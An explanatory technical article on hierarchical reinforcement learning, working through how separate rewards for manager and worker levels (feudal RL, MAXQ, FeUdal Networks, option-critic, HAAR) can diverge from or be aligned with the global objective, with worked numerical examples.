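# Can hierarchical reinforcement learning divide a global objective into rewards for each level without misalignment?

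## What does it mean for the levels of a hierarchical learner to be aligned?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent, or a team of agents, into levels. The higher levels set goals, the lower levels carry them out, and designers often train each level on its own reward. Because the levels then maximise different quantities, a level may increase its own reward without improving performance on the whole task. A level is aligned when its reward and performance on the whole task improve together, though the word can cover stronger or weaker claims.

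### Reward, return and advantage

Suppose, for example, that a warehouse has four robots, two serving the north area and two the south. Each area has a sub-manager that gives goals to its two robots, and one manager gives goals to both sub-managers. The managers, like the robots' controllers, are learned programs. At every time step, each robot observes its surroundings and takes an action (drive, turn, pick up, put down). The state of the warehouse then changes, and the environment gives a reward, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 for each parcel that a robot sets down at the packing station, and 0 otherwise. A robot's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The policy may fix one action for each situation or assign a probability to each of several actions.

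The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards weighted less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, define it in the standard way:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the next step and γ, the discount factor, is a number below one. If γ is 0.9, a reward that comes twenty steps after R₁ has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If γ is 0.99, its weight is 0.82. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. This sum, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still matter. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* justifies discounting by the intuition that "cash now is better than cash later" and by the fact that an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite number.

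Because policies and environments both involve chance, training aims to maximize the expected return. In the warehouse, the hierarchy's global objective, written J_global below, is the team return, which is the expected return of all four robots together.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The advantage A(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, minus V(s). Suppose a robot at a junction can expect a return of 9 if it turns left and 5 if it turns right, and its policy picks each direction half the time. The value of the junction is then 7, and the advantage is +2 for turning left and −2 for turning right. The advantage always averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so it measures how a choice compares with the policy's average, regardless of how good the state is. A goal can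 also have an advantage, because a manager's action is to send a goal.

### Why learners have levels

Long tasks with delayed rewards are hard for a learner without levels. If a good decision in the warehouse pays off 200 steps later, the learner has to work out which of 200 actions led to the reward, and a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step reduces the reward to 13 per cent of its value. A manager that decides once every ten steps has only twenty decisions to consider, and if the same discount factor applies per decision, the reward keeps 82 per cent of its value.

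Klissarov and colleagues count this easier assignment of credit among the main benefits of hierarchy, along with better exploration and the reuse of skills in new tasks. Exploration improves because the agent commits to a course for a while. A robot that picks a random direction at every step mostly wanders around its starting point, whereas a sub-manager that picks a random aisle sends the robot right across the area. None of this raises the best attainable return. According to the survey, single actions alone can always represent an optimal policy, while a fixed set of skills may exclude it. The advantage of a hierarchy is faster learning, but only if the division suits the task, and finding a good division can take more data than solving the task without one.

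The warehouse's three levels (manager, sub-managers and workers) follow *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025). A sub-manager sends each of its workers a new goal every α steps, and the manager sends each sub-manager a new goal every Kα steps. In one of the paper's experiments, where simulated robots explore a grid, α is 5 and K is 2. With these values, at step 0 the warehouse manager might set the north sub-manager the goal of clearing a backlog of heavy goods. The sub-manager turns this into one goal per robot at step 0 and another at step 5, the robots act at every step from 0 to 9, and the manager sets a new goal at step 10. The goals are actually vectors of numbers, which acquire meaning only through training. Other hierarchies let a goal run until some condition ends it, but fixed durations make the arithmetic easier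 to follow.

Each level's discount factor applies to that level's own steps. A γ of 0.9 at every level therefore gives a robot an effective horizon of 10 time steps, a sub-manager 50 and the manager 100. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also uses separate discount factors in its two-level method, which rewards the lower level with the upper level's advantage.

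### Feudal reinforcement learning

This chain of command goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), which models the learner on a medieval fiefdom. Each manager has full control over the tasks, rewards and punishments of the level below, and answers to a manager of its own.

Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out the task it was set, whether or not this helped with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that fails at its task gets no reward, even if its actions happened to accomplish the manager's task. The rule is meant to let the lower levels become competent early, while the upper levels are still setting the wrong tasks.

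Information hiding restricts the information available to each level, which leaves each level with far fewer situations to learn about. A manager observes the state only in as much detail as its own choices require. Its sub-managers do not observe the task it received from above, and its superior does not observe the choices it made to fulfil that task. Managers do need information about when a task counts as done and what its cost was.

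Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager at an intermediate level could order a move north, south, east or west to a neighbouring region, or a search of the present one. Each manager learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, and it updated an estimate only when the levels below had carried out its order. The feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning on the undivided maze, because it wasted many moves on impossible or pointless orders, but later it learned much faster. The same pattern returned when they moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned to move around the maze and only the search had to change.

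Little effort went into tuning either learner, so the curves show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. The division itself also led the agent to choose worse moves in some places. At one square, for example, the trained system moved north although south was better.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that under reward hiding, only the top manager receives the reward from the environment. The lower levels can therefore be misaligned with the team's objective. Suppose a sub-manager sends a robot to an aisle from which nobody has ordered anything. The robot earns its full reward for driving there, even though the trip adds nothing to the team return. It would earn nothing for ignoring the goal and delivering a parcel, which would raise the team return. Because a feudal worker is rewarded for obedience, earning its reward helps the team only as much as the goals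 it is given do. Dayan and Hinton openly accepted this and did not prove that the separate rewards add up to the global objective.

In MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, alignment researchers Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem for any system built from parts. They call it subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping subsystems from working against each other. In their example, an agent that builds houses should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, because a subgoal has to "point back" to the main goal.

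### Three claims under one word

Suppose we train one level while the policies of all the others stay fixed. Let x be that level's policy, J_level(x) its expected return under its own reward, and J_global(x) the expected return of the whole hierarchy. Calling the level aligned might mean any of the following.

- *Same optimum*: any policy x that maximises J_level also maximises J_global.
- *Same improvements*: a change of policy raises J_level exactly when it raises J_global.
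- *Joint optimum*: once every level has maximised its own objective, the levels together achieve the highest J_global that any combination of policies could achieve.

From here on, "aligned" without further comment means same improvements. That claim includes same optimum. If a policy maximised J_level and some other policy had a higher J_global, switching to the other would have to raise J_level as well, and J_level was already at its maximum. The converse fails, as invented figures for one robot in the warehouse make plain:

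| Robot's policy | J_global | A J_level with the same optimum only | J_level = 0.5·J_global + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches parcels, returns by the short route | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Fetches parcels, returns by the long route | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly waits at the shelf | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Both level objectives rank the short route first. But under the objective in the middle column, a robot that now takes the long route would raise its score from 1 to 5 by waiting at the shelf instead, while its score on the global objective would fall from 6 to 2. This disagreement would be harmless if training were certain to find the best policy, but training proceeds by small changes and often stops early, so the ranking of mediocre policies matters a good deal.

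The last column shows a relation that rules such reversals out:

J_level = a·J_global + b, with a above zero.

For any two policies x and x′ of the level, subtracting one equation from the other gives

J_level(x′) − J_level(x) = a·[J_global(x′) − J_global(x)].

The constant b cancels, and since a is positive, the two differences always have the same sign. The two objectives therefore have the same improvements, and so the same optimum. Methods that adjust a policy along the slope of its objective move it in the same direction under either objective, because the slope of J_level is a times the slope of J_global. The factor a changes only the length of the step.

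The argument requires that a and b do not depend on the policy being trained. They may depend on the other levels, but then a level's scores from before and after a change in another level are not comparable. Suppose the robot scores 6 when J_global is 6. Its sub-manager then changes its policy, which lowers b from 3 to 1, and J_global rises to 8. The robot now scores 5, even though the team is doing better.

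Marzi and colleagues derive a relation of this form for every level. For the manager, the relation is an equality (a is 1 and b is 0) if all workers are alike. For sub-managers and workers, the result is a positive constant times the gain in the global objective over the old policies, plus another constant, and it holds only approximately, for discount factors close to one. Their theorems are stated in terms of maxima, which corresponds to "same optimum". The algebra behind them also supports "same improvements", to the extent that the approximation is good.

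If J_level strays from the straight line by at most ε, two policies with the same J_global can differ in J_level by up to 2ε. Any gain in J_level above 2ε is therefore a real gain in J_global, and a smaller one may not be. The policy that maximises J_level can fall short of the best J_global by at most 2ε/a, where a is the line's slope. If a is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, gains in J_level above 0.4 are real, and the shortfall in J_global is at most 0.8.

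Even when the relation holds exactly, the levels may not reach the joint optimum. Suppose every level in the warehouse trains on the global objective itself, so that a is 1 and b is 0 throughout. The manager asks only for small parts, which the robots handle well, and the team return is 6. If the manager asked for heavy goods and the robots could handle them, the return would be 10. But the robots have never learned to handle heavy goods, so the return would be 0 if the manager asked for them now. If the robots trained for heavy goods while the manager kept asking for small parts, they would lose some of their skill with small parts and the return would drop to 5. Each level has therefore maximised its own objective given what the other does. The relation only compares policies of one level while the others stay fixed, and getting from 6 to 10 requires two levels to change together.

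## Why do separate rewards for each level usually cost something?

A level's own reward usually covers only part of what its choices affect. If a warehouse robot is rewarded for leaving an aisle quickly, it will take the nearest exit, even when that lengthens the rest of its journey. Dietterich (2000) defined this kind of loss precisely in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

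### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, and those into smaller subtasks, down to single actions. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, and the programmer can also attach a pseudo-reward to each state in which the subtask may end. Each subtask's policy learns to maximise the environment's rewards while the subtask runs, plus the pseudo-reward at its end. The pseudo-reward is used only for learning and does not count towards the return.

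Dietterich separates two standards for the policy that comes out:

- *Hierarchical optimality*: the policy earns the highest return of all the policies that the hierarchy permits. This is the same as the joint optimum.
- *Recursive optimality*: each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

In his example, a robot in the left of two rooms has to reach a goal in the right one, and every move gives a reward of −1. Two doors connect the rooms. Just beyond the upper door the goal is 2 moves away, and just beyond the lower door it is 6 moves away. The first subtask ends as soon as the robot has left the left room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at either door. The second ends at the goal. Suppose the robot starts 4 moves from the upper exit and 2 from the lower one (these two distances are illustrative):

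| Exit | Moves to the exit | Moves from there to the goal | Reward of the first subtask | Return of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4 | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | −2 | −8 |

The first subtask's reward is highest when the agent goes through the lower door, and the second subtask then takes the shortest path from there. Each subtask's policy is the best for its own reward, so the result is recursively optimal, but the return is 2 lower than the hierarchy could achieve. The first subtask fails even the earlier test of same optimum.

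Separate rewards usually lower the total return because a subtask's reward leaves out what happens after the subtask ends. MAXQ splits the value of a state into the reward expected within the current subtask and the reward expected after it, which Dietterich calls the completion value. He proves that the parts always add up to the return of the whole. In his taxi example, a driver takes one action to reach a passenger, one to pick her up and eight to deliver her. Each action earns −1, and the delivery earns 20. The hierarchy computes −1 for the move, −1 for the pick-up and 12 for the rest, which add up to the correct total of 10. Splitting the value therefore loses nothing by itself, and the loss begins when each subtask maximises only its own part. In the two-room example, the choice of door also changes the completion value from −2 to −6, but the first subtask's reward does not include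 this change. The conflict disappears when a subtask can end in only one state, which Dietterich thinks is why earlier researchers had not noticed it.

The programmer could repair the example by setting the pseudo-rewards at the two doors to −2 and −6. The first subtask would then score −6 and −8, as the whole task does. But these pseudo-rewards are the completion values, and finding them means solving the rest of the task. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses, solves the hierarchy, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated solving may take as long as solving the undivided task. In his experiments, Dietterich used a cruder scheme, with a pseudo-reward of 0 for desired endings and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for all others.

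Even then, the programmer can easily make mistakes. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the second subtask end either at the goal or on leaving the right room. Most squares are closer to a door than to the goal, so the robot moves back and forth between the rooms forever. It never reaches the goal, even though it completes each subtask by the shortest route.

Dietterich accepted recursive optimality because it lets a learner solve a subtask without regard to where it will be used, reuse the solution elsewhere, and ignore parts of the state that don't matter within the subtask. His algorithm provably converges to a recursively optimal policy, and in his experiments it learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when subtasks could ignore those parts. To recover some of the lost return, a designer can pass the relevant facts to a subtask as parameters, as *A Tutorial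 on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out. If the robot is given its final destination when it leaves a room, it can choose the door that minimises total travelling time, but it has to learn which door suits each destination.

### Rewards for approaching a goal

When a learned manager sets the goals, nobody writes out the subtasks by hand, and the worker's reward usually measures how closely it has followed its instructions. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, applied the feudal scheme to teams in this way. In their first experiment, one agent sees which of several landmarks is the true target but cannot move, while a second can move but does not know the target. The first acts as the manager and assigns a landmark to the second, the worker. Up to a constant factor, the rewards at each step are:

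worker's reward = −(distance from the worker to the *assigned* landmark)

manager's reward = −(distance from the worker to the *true* target)

The worker now starts halfway between a red and a blue landmark, one unit from each. Blue is the true target, but the manager assigns red. As the worker walks to red, its own reward per step rises from −1 to its maximum of 0, while the task reward falls from −1 to −2.

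Something similar happened when Ahilan and Dayan trained with 12 landmarks. For the first 10,000 episodes they trained only the worker, while an untrained manager picked landmarks roughly at random and so was right about one time in twelve. The worker's reward still rose. They regard this as an advantage, because a worker that reliably goes where it is sent gives the manager something predictable to learn from. The manager later learned to assign the correct landmark every time. The two distances were then the same, so the worker was in effect maximising the global objective.

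The hierarchy finished with an average reward of −7.8 per episode. MADDPG, a method that trained both agents on the shared reward and pooled their observations during training, reached −16.0. Walking to the centre of the landmarks gives −19.6. With only three landmarks, the hierarchy and MADDPG scored almost the same, at −6.63 and −6.58. Separate rewards therefore helped when the shared reward was hard to learn from. But Ahilan and Dayan gave the manager a list of goals that always included the true one, and they say their result depends on "an adequate set of subgoals". The benefit also depended on how long each goal lasted, since the hierarchy did no better than MADDPG when the manager could change its message at every step.

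Most tasks come without such a list. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the manager learn its own goals. The manager's network compresses what it observes into a list of numbers, the state s, and the goal g is a direction in which this list should change. The worker's reward for following goals is

r_t = (1/c) · Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1, …, c.

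The first term in the brackets is the change in the state over the last i steps, and the second is the goal set i steps ago. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The reward averages this cosine over the last c steps, and c was 10 in the experiments. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as goals because a worker can more reliably shift the state in a given direction than bring it to an arbitrary point.

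The cosine does not depend on how far the worker moves, however. If the goal is "east", a worker that moves one unit east per step and a worker that moves a tenth of a unit both score 1 per step. If a parcel lies ten units to the east, the first worker reaches it in 10 steps and the second in 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the team receives 0.90 of the parcel's reward with the first worker and 0.37 with the second, although both workers receive the same goal reward per step.

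Vezhnevets and colleagues did not rely on this reward alone. Where Dayan and Hinton had hidden the environment's reward from the lower levels, they trained the worker on a weighted sum:

worker's objective = environment's return + w · (return from following goals)

This lets the lower level disobey a goal when doing so earns enough reward. Suppose a goal sends a robot on a detour that earns 3 in goal rewards but makes the team lose one parcel, worth 1. The robot will take the detour if 3w is greater than 1, so if the weight w is above one third. A smaller weight avoids the detour but also weakens the effect of good goals. In trials with weights between 0 and 1, higher weights went with higher scores in the Atari games Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best weight could be lower, so the weight is another setting the designer has to tune.

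The whole system did well where rewards were far apart. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it solved the first room within 200 million observations, while a network without levels needed more than 300 million. It later scored up to 2,600 points, while the network without levels stayed at 400 for a long time. The network without levels did better in Seaquest and Breakout, where quick rewards matter more. These results come from learning curves that average the best five of 100 runs with randomly drawn settings, so they indicate what a well-tuned system can reach more than what a typical run achieves.

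Ma and Wu (2020), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, give each junction's controller an even broader mix of rewards: its local traffic reward, a bonus for moving in the direction its regional manager has set, a discounted share of the same two rewards at neighbouring junctions, and the manager's own reward. In simulations of an artificial street grid and of Monaco, this mix outperformed earlier methods on almost every measure, including queue length and trip delay. Because a controller's reward also depends on its neighbours' traffic, it gains less by sending its own queue into a street that is already full.

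### The choice of goals

A manager can also fail because the space of possible goals makes good ones hard to find. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) tested this on a simulated robot arm in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*. They used a two-level learner in which the manager gave the worker target positions as x, y and z coordinates, and they varied how those positions were represented. Rotating the axes made no difference, and adding a little random noise had a negligible effect. But when they added a fourth coordinate that was always zero, the learner failed to converge in 100 epochs of training, although 10 had been enough without it. A single-level learner performed as well with the extra coordinate as without it.

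They think the manager could not learn that only a small part of its goal space was valid. It kept sending goals with a nonzero fourth coordinate, which no movement of the arm can produce. They tried two known remedies: penalizing goals that the worker could not reach, and replacing the goals in the manager's stored experience with what the worker actually achieved. Neither solved the problem. One useless coordinate made an otherwise working system fail, though the experiments cover only two simple tasks.

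No single choice of goals suits every task, either. In experiments with simulated walking robots, *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) found that the best features to use as goals differed significantly from task to task. Vezhnevets and colleagues got much worse results when their goals specified places instead of directions.

### A bound on the lost return

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much return a goal space can cost at most, and how to learn one that costs little. (In HIRO, their earlier method, they had picked part of the raw state by hand to serve as goals.) They measure the loss as

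lost return = the largest value, over all states s, of V*(s) − V_hier(s).

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s when any behaviour is available. V_hier(s) is the best expected return from s when the manager can act only by sending goals to its worker. In the two-room example, the programmer's hierarchy has only one order, "leave the room", so the manager cannot tell the worker to use the upper door. Without discounting, this makes V_hier(s) at least 2 lower than V*(s).

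Take first the case where the manager sends a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and every action, some goal makes the worker behave almost as if it had taken that action: the probability of any outcome at the next step differs by at most ε. Then

lost return ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · R_max · ε,

where R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring. Let R_max be 1 and ε be 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9 the bound is 1.8. Returns then lie between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20, and a guarantee of 1.8 is useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is 198, while no two policies can differ by more than 200. The guarantee has become almost empty, because small errors at each step can add up over a long horizon.

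If the manager holds each goal for c steps, the general bound simplifies, once its weights are summed, to

lost return ≤ 2γ/[(1−γ)(1−γᶜ)] · R_max · ε.

For a discount factor of 0.99 and goals that last ten steps, the same ε gives about 21 out of a possible 200. But this improvement requires ε to cover whole stretches of behaviour. For any way of acting over ten steps, some goal must lead the worker through nearly the same states with nearly the same probabilities. The state at the end of the ten steps carries 91 per cent of the weight in this comparison.

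Nachum and colleagues turn this condition into a training objective for the function that translates states into goals. Their guarantee then also requires the worker's reward to include two terms besides the usual penalty for distance from the goal. One favours states common in past experience, and the other favours a spread of outcomes over a single one. In tests where a simulated four-legged robot had to get through mazes and push blocks, theirs was the only learned goal space that performed nearly as well as the robot's true x and y coordinates, which served as the ideal. Most of the alternatives made no progress.

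This is a strong answer to the problem of goal spaces, but its assumptions limit what it says about alignment. The bound applies to the best possible manager, working with a worker that has perfectly maximised its modified reward for every goal. It also requires the condition on ε to hold in every state and for every behaviour, whereas training can only reduce an average over the states the agent has visited. Under these assumptions, the two levels together come within a known distance of the joint optimum. The bound does not cover earlier stages of training. While the manager is still sending bad goals, a worker that gets better at following them can lower the return, as in the example of the red and blue landmarks.

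### One reward for every level

The conflict between rewards disappears if every level trains on the environment's return. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) shows how to do this for options. An option is a lower-level policy with a termination function, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. A top-level policy chooses an option, which acts until it stops, and then the top level chooses again.

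Bacon and colleagues derive the slope of the expected return with respect to both parts of an option. The policy inside the option shifts towards actions with a higher expected return, counting everything that happens after the option has ended. For the termination function, the deciding quantity is the advantage of carrying on:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s).

Q(s, o) is the expected return from continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from letting the top level choose afresh. If A = Q(s, o) − V(s) is negative, training raises the probability of stopping the option in that state, and if A is positive, training lowers it. According to the paper, methods with a separate reward for each subgoal ignore how a change in one option affects the overall objective. In the paper's method, every level's objective is J_global, so every level is aligned.

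Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a small environment with four connected rooms. When they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the learner with options recovered faster than learners without them. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had programmed it to treat doorways as useful.

But options learned this way often stop being useful as options. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, typically either a single option takes over the whole task or the top level switches options at every step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes this to the fact, noted earlier, that an optimal policy never needs more than single actions. The return therefore does not favour longer options over shorter ones, or several options over one.

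The formula for A shows why options shrink. Suppose the top level always picks the option with the highest estimated value. V(s) is then the highest Q in that state, so A is never positive, and training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. If the current option is worth 7.0 and another is worth 7.1, A is −0.1, and the current option becomes more likely to stop for a gain of only 0.1. Even when two options are equally good, estimation errors will make one look slightly better at some times and the other at other times. Whenever the current option looks worse, it becomes more likely to stop. An option that stops with probability 0.1 at each step lasts ten steps on average, but one that stops with probability 0.8 lasts only 1.25. The top level is then making nearly one decision per action, so the hierarchy no longer makes credit assignment easier, which was the reason for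 using it.

The other outcome, in which one option learns the whole task, can occur without any error, because a single option's policy can be as expressive as the policy of a learner without levels. An option that happens to be slightly better early on is also likely to run more often, gain more experience and improve more than the others.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new option has to beat the current one. With a margin of 0.5, an advantage of −0.1 no longer makes the option stop, so options last longer. But the margin is not part of the task. If another option is worth 0.3 more, the learner passes up that gain. The designer has preserved the hierarchy by giving one part of it an objective slightly different from the global one.

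Researchers still train on the return. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) restates both of Bacon and colleagues' theorems for neural networks that use only a few of their parts at a time. But according to Klissarov and colleagues, much of the work on learning options has gone into finding a separate reward for each option, which brings back the risk that an option's reward will diverge from the return.

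Vezhnevets and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their system scored more than twenty times as high as the published option-critic result in the game Asterix, but it also used a stronger learning algorithm, so this is weak evidence about the rewards. In a better test, they kept their own network and changed only how it was trained. When they dropped the reward for following goals and trained the manager through the worker, much as in the option-critic, performance fell well below that of the full system. A worker trained only to follow goals did better, but still worse than the full system's worker, which learned from both rewards.

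## How can a worker be rewarded with its manager's advantage?

A worker rewarded for following goals may act against the overall task, and a worker trained only on the environment's reward gets little feedback when rewards are rare. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* introduces HAAR, which avoids both problems by rewarding the worker according to how much its last few steps increased the manager's expected return.

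### The method

HAAR has one manager and one worker. The manager chooses from a small set of skills, six in the experiments, and the worker carries out the chosen skill for k steps. The goal is only a skill's number and doesn't specify a place or direction. A single neural network contains all the skills. It takes the skill's number and the robot's joint angles and outputs the next movement. The manager observes more than the worker, including walls and the target. Its reward for a choice is the sum of the environment's rewards over the k steps.

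At the end of such a block of k steps, each step in it earns the worker the same reward:

worker's reward per step = (1/k) · [R + γ_m·V(s′) − V(s)]

R is the environment's total reward during the block, and s and s′ are the states at the block's start and end. V is the manager's value function, and γ_m is the manager's per-decision discount factor. The expression in brackets is the one-step residual, a sample estimate of the manager's advantage.

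Suppose γ_m is 0.99, and a block of ten steps starts in a state with a value of 7 and brings no reward from the environment. If the block ends in a state with a value of 9, the residual is 0.99·9 − 7 = 1.91, and the worker receives 0.191 for each step. If it ends in a state with a value of 6, the residual is −1.06, and the worker receives −0.106 for each step. The worker therefore learns after every block whether it made progress, even if the nearest reward from the environment is hundreds of steps away. But within a block, it receives the same reward for a useful step as for a harmful one. Li and colleagues chose the even split because the worker cannot tell one situation in the task from another.

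After some pre-training of the skills, the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run both levels together and record a batch of experience.
2. In the worker's records, replace the environment's reward with the reward above.
3. Update the manager on the environment's reward.
4. Update the worker on its new reward.
5. Shorten k slightly, down to a fixed minimum.

Both updates use TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how much a policy can change in one update. Long skills help the robot explore early in training, and shorter ones later give the manager finer control. The minimum skill length keeps skills from shrinking to single actions, as options often do in the option-critic.

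HAAR does not need to measure the distance between a state and a goal, so it avoids the sensitivity to the choice of goal space that Dwiel and colleagues found.

### The performance-difference lemma

The proof that HAAR's worker is aligned starts from a result in reinforcement learning without levels, the performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It compares any two policies, an old one and a new one:

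J(new) − J(old) = E_new[A(s₀,a₀) + γA(s₁,a₁) + γ²A(s₂,a₂) + …]

J is the expected return, and A is the advantage under the *old* policy. E_new is the average over the situations and actions that occur under the *new* policy. We can therefore measure how much better the new policy is by following it and adding up how much better each of its choices is than the old policy's average. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ, but the version above omits that factor, as does the course note *Performance Difference Lemma*.

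For the proof, replace each advantage with reward plus discounted next value minus current value, where the values are those of the old policy. On average this makes no difference, because that is how the advantage is defined. The first three terms are then

[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)].

The first bracket contributes +γV(s₁) and the second −γV(s₁), so the two cancel. V(s₂) cancels in the same way, which makes this a telescoping sum. What remains is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ − V(s₀) + γ³V(s₃). As we add more steps, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving the return of the new policy minus V(s₀). The average of V(s₀) is J(old).

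Suppose an agent passes through states with old values of 5, 6 and 8, then earns a reward of 10, and the task ends. There are no other rewards, and γ is 0.9. The three brackets are

- 0.9·6 − 5 = 0.4,
- 0.9·8 − 6 = 1.2,
- 10 − 8 = 2.

The discounted sum of the advantages is 0.4 + 0.9·1.2 + 0.81·2 = 3.1. This equals the return, 0.81·10 = 8.1, minus the starting value of 5.

The lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, whereas a learner usually has data only from the old one. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". A new policy can look better in all the familiar states and still do worse, because it leads the agent to unfamiliar ones. Their remedy is to follow the new policy only with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. They prove that the gain is then at least

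α/(1−γ) · [Ā − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α))].

Here Ā is the new policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any single state. Suppose γ = 0.9, Ā = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Switching completely to the new policy (α = 1) gives a lower bound of −2.6, so the new policy may be much worse. With α = 0.02, the bound is about +0.008, which guarantees a tiny improvement. TRPO limits the size of its updates for the same reason.

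### From the lemma to the worker's objective

The manager's case is simple. While the worker's policy stays fixed, the manager trains on the environment's reward, so its objective is J_global itself.

For the worker, we apply the telescoping sum to whole blocks. Let δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on be the one-step residuals of successive blocks, with V taken from the old policies. If the manager stays the same and the worker changes, then

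J_global(new) − J_global(old) = E_new[δ₀ + γ_m·δ₁ + γ_m²·δ₂ + …].

The worker's own return adds up the same residuals with different weights. Each block pays δ/k at each of its k steps, and the worker discounts by its own factor γ_w at every step. Within one block, the weights add up to

c = (1 + γ_w + … + γ_wᵏ⁻¹)/k = (1 − γ_wᵏ)/(k(1 − γ_w)).

If γ_w is 0.99 and k is 10, c is about 0.96. Because each block starts k steps after the last, the worker's objective is

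J_worker = c · E_new[δ₀ + γ_wᵏ·δ₁ + γ_w²ᵏ·δ₂ + …].

The two sums are the same if γ_wᵏ equals γ_m, that is, if both levels discount equally over a block. In that case

J_worker = c · [J_global(new) − J_global(old)].

This has the form a·J_global + b, where a = c and b = −c·J_global(old). Neither a nor b depends on the new worker policy, so the worker is aligned.

The constant in the published proof lacks the factor 1/k, although the paper's definition of the reward includes it. The conclusion still holds because k stays the same during an update and the constant is positive either way.

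Li and colleagues state three conditions under which the two levels together improve with every update:

- the learning algorithm at each level never lowers that level's own objective;
- only one level changes at a time;
- both discount factors are close to one, and k is not exceptionally large.

TRPO meets the first condition only approximately. In practice, HAAR violates the second condition because it updates both levels from the same batch. The third condition is a substitute for matching the discount factors exactly, and how well it works depends on the settings. Marzi and colleagues build on the same lemma for their three-level hierarchy.

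### Expected advantage and one-step residual

The paper defines the manager's advantage A(s,g) as an expectation under the old policies, so for a given state and goal it is a fixed number, however well the worker now carries out the goal. A worker rewarded with this number would gain nothing within the block by doing better.

Suppose the manager makes one decision per episode, picking each of two skills half the time. With the old worker, fetching a parcel succeeds half the time, earning 10 for success and 0 for failure, so it is worth 5 on average. Sweeping the floor always earns 3. The value of the starting state is the average of 5 and 3, which is 4.

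| What happens | Expected advantage under the old policies | One-step residual |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching succeeds | 5 − 4 = +1 | 10 − 4 = +6 |
| Fetching fails | 5 − 4 = +1 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Sweeping | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

If the worker improves so that fetching succeeds 80 per cent of the time, fetching is worth 8 and the global objective rises from 4 to 5.5. If the worker's reward is the expected advantage, its average is 0 both before the improvement (half of +1 and half of −1) and after it. If the reward is the residual, the average reward for fetching rises from 1 to 0.8·6 − 0.2·4 = 4. The overall average rises from 0 to 0.5·4 − 0.5·1 = 1.5, which equals the gain in the global objective.

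The distinction matters only in a hierarchy. Without levels, the environment alone determines what happens after an agent takes an action in a given state, so a residual averages to the same advantage under the old policy and the new one. In a hierarchy, what happens after the manager sends a goal also depends on the worker, so when the worker changes, the advantage computed for the old worker is out of date. The telescoping sum remains correct because it uses the rewards and states that occur with the new worker.

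HAAR's formula rewards the worker with the residual, as the proof requires. Li and colleagues introduce it as a one-step estimate of the advantage, made "for simplicity". A neural network that predicts each goal's expected advantage could give a less noisy estimate, but the more accurate its predictions were, the less the worker's reward would depend on what the worker did. The variation around the expected advantage is partly luck, but it is also the only part of the reward that reflects the worker's performance within the block.

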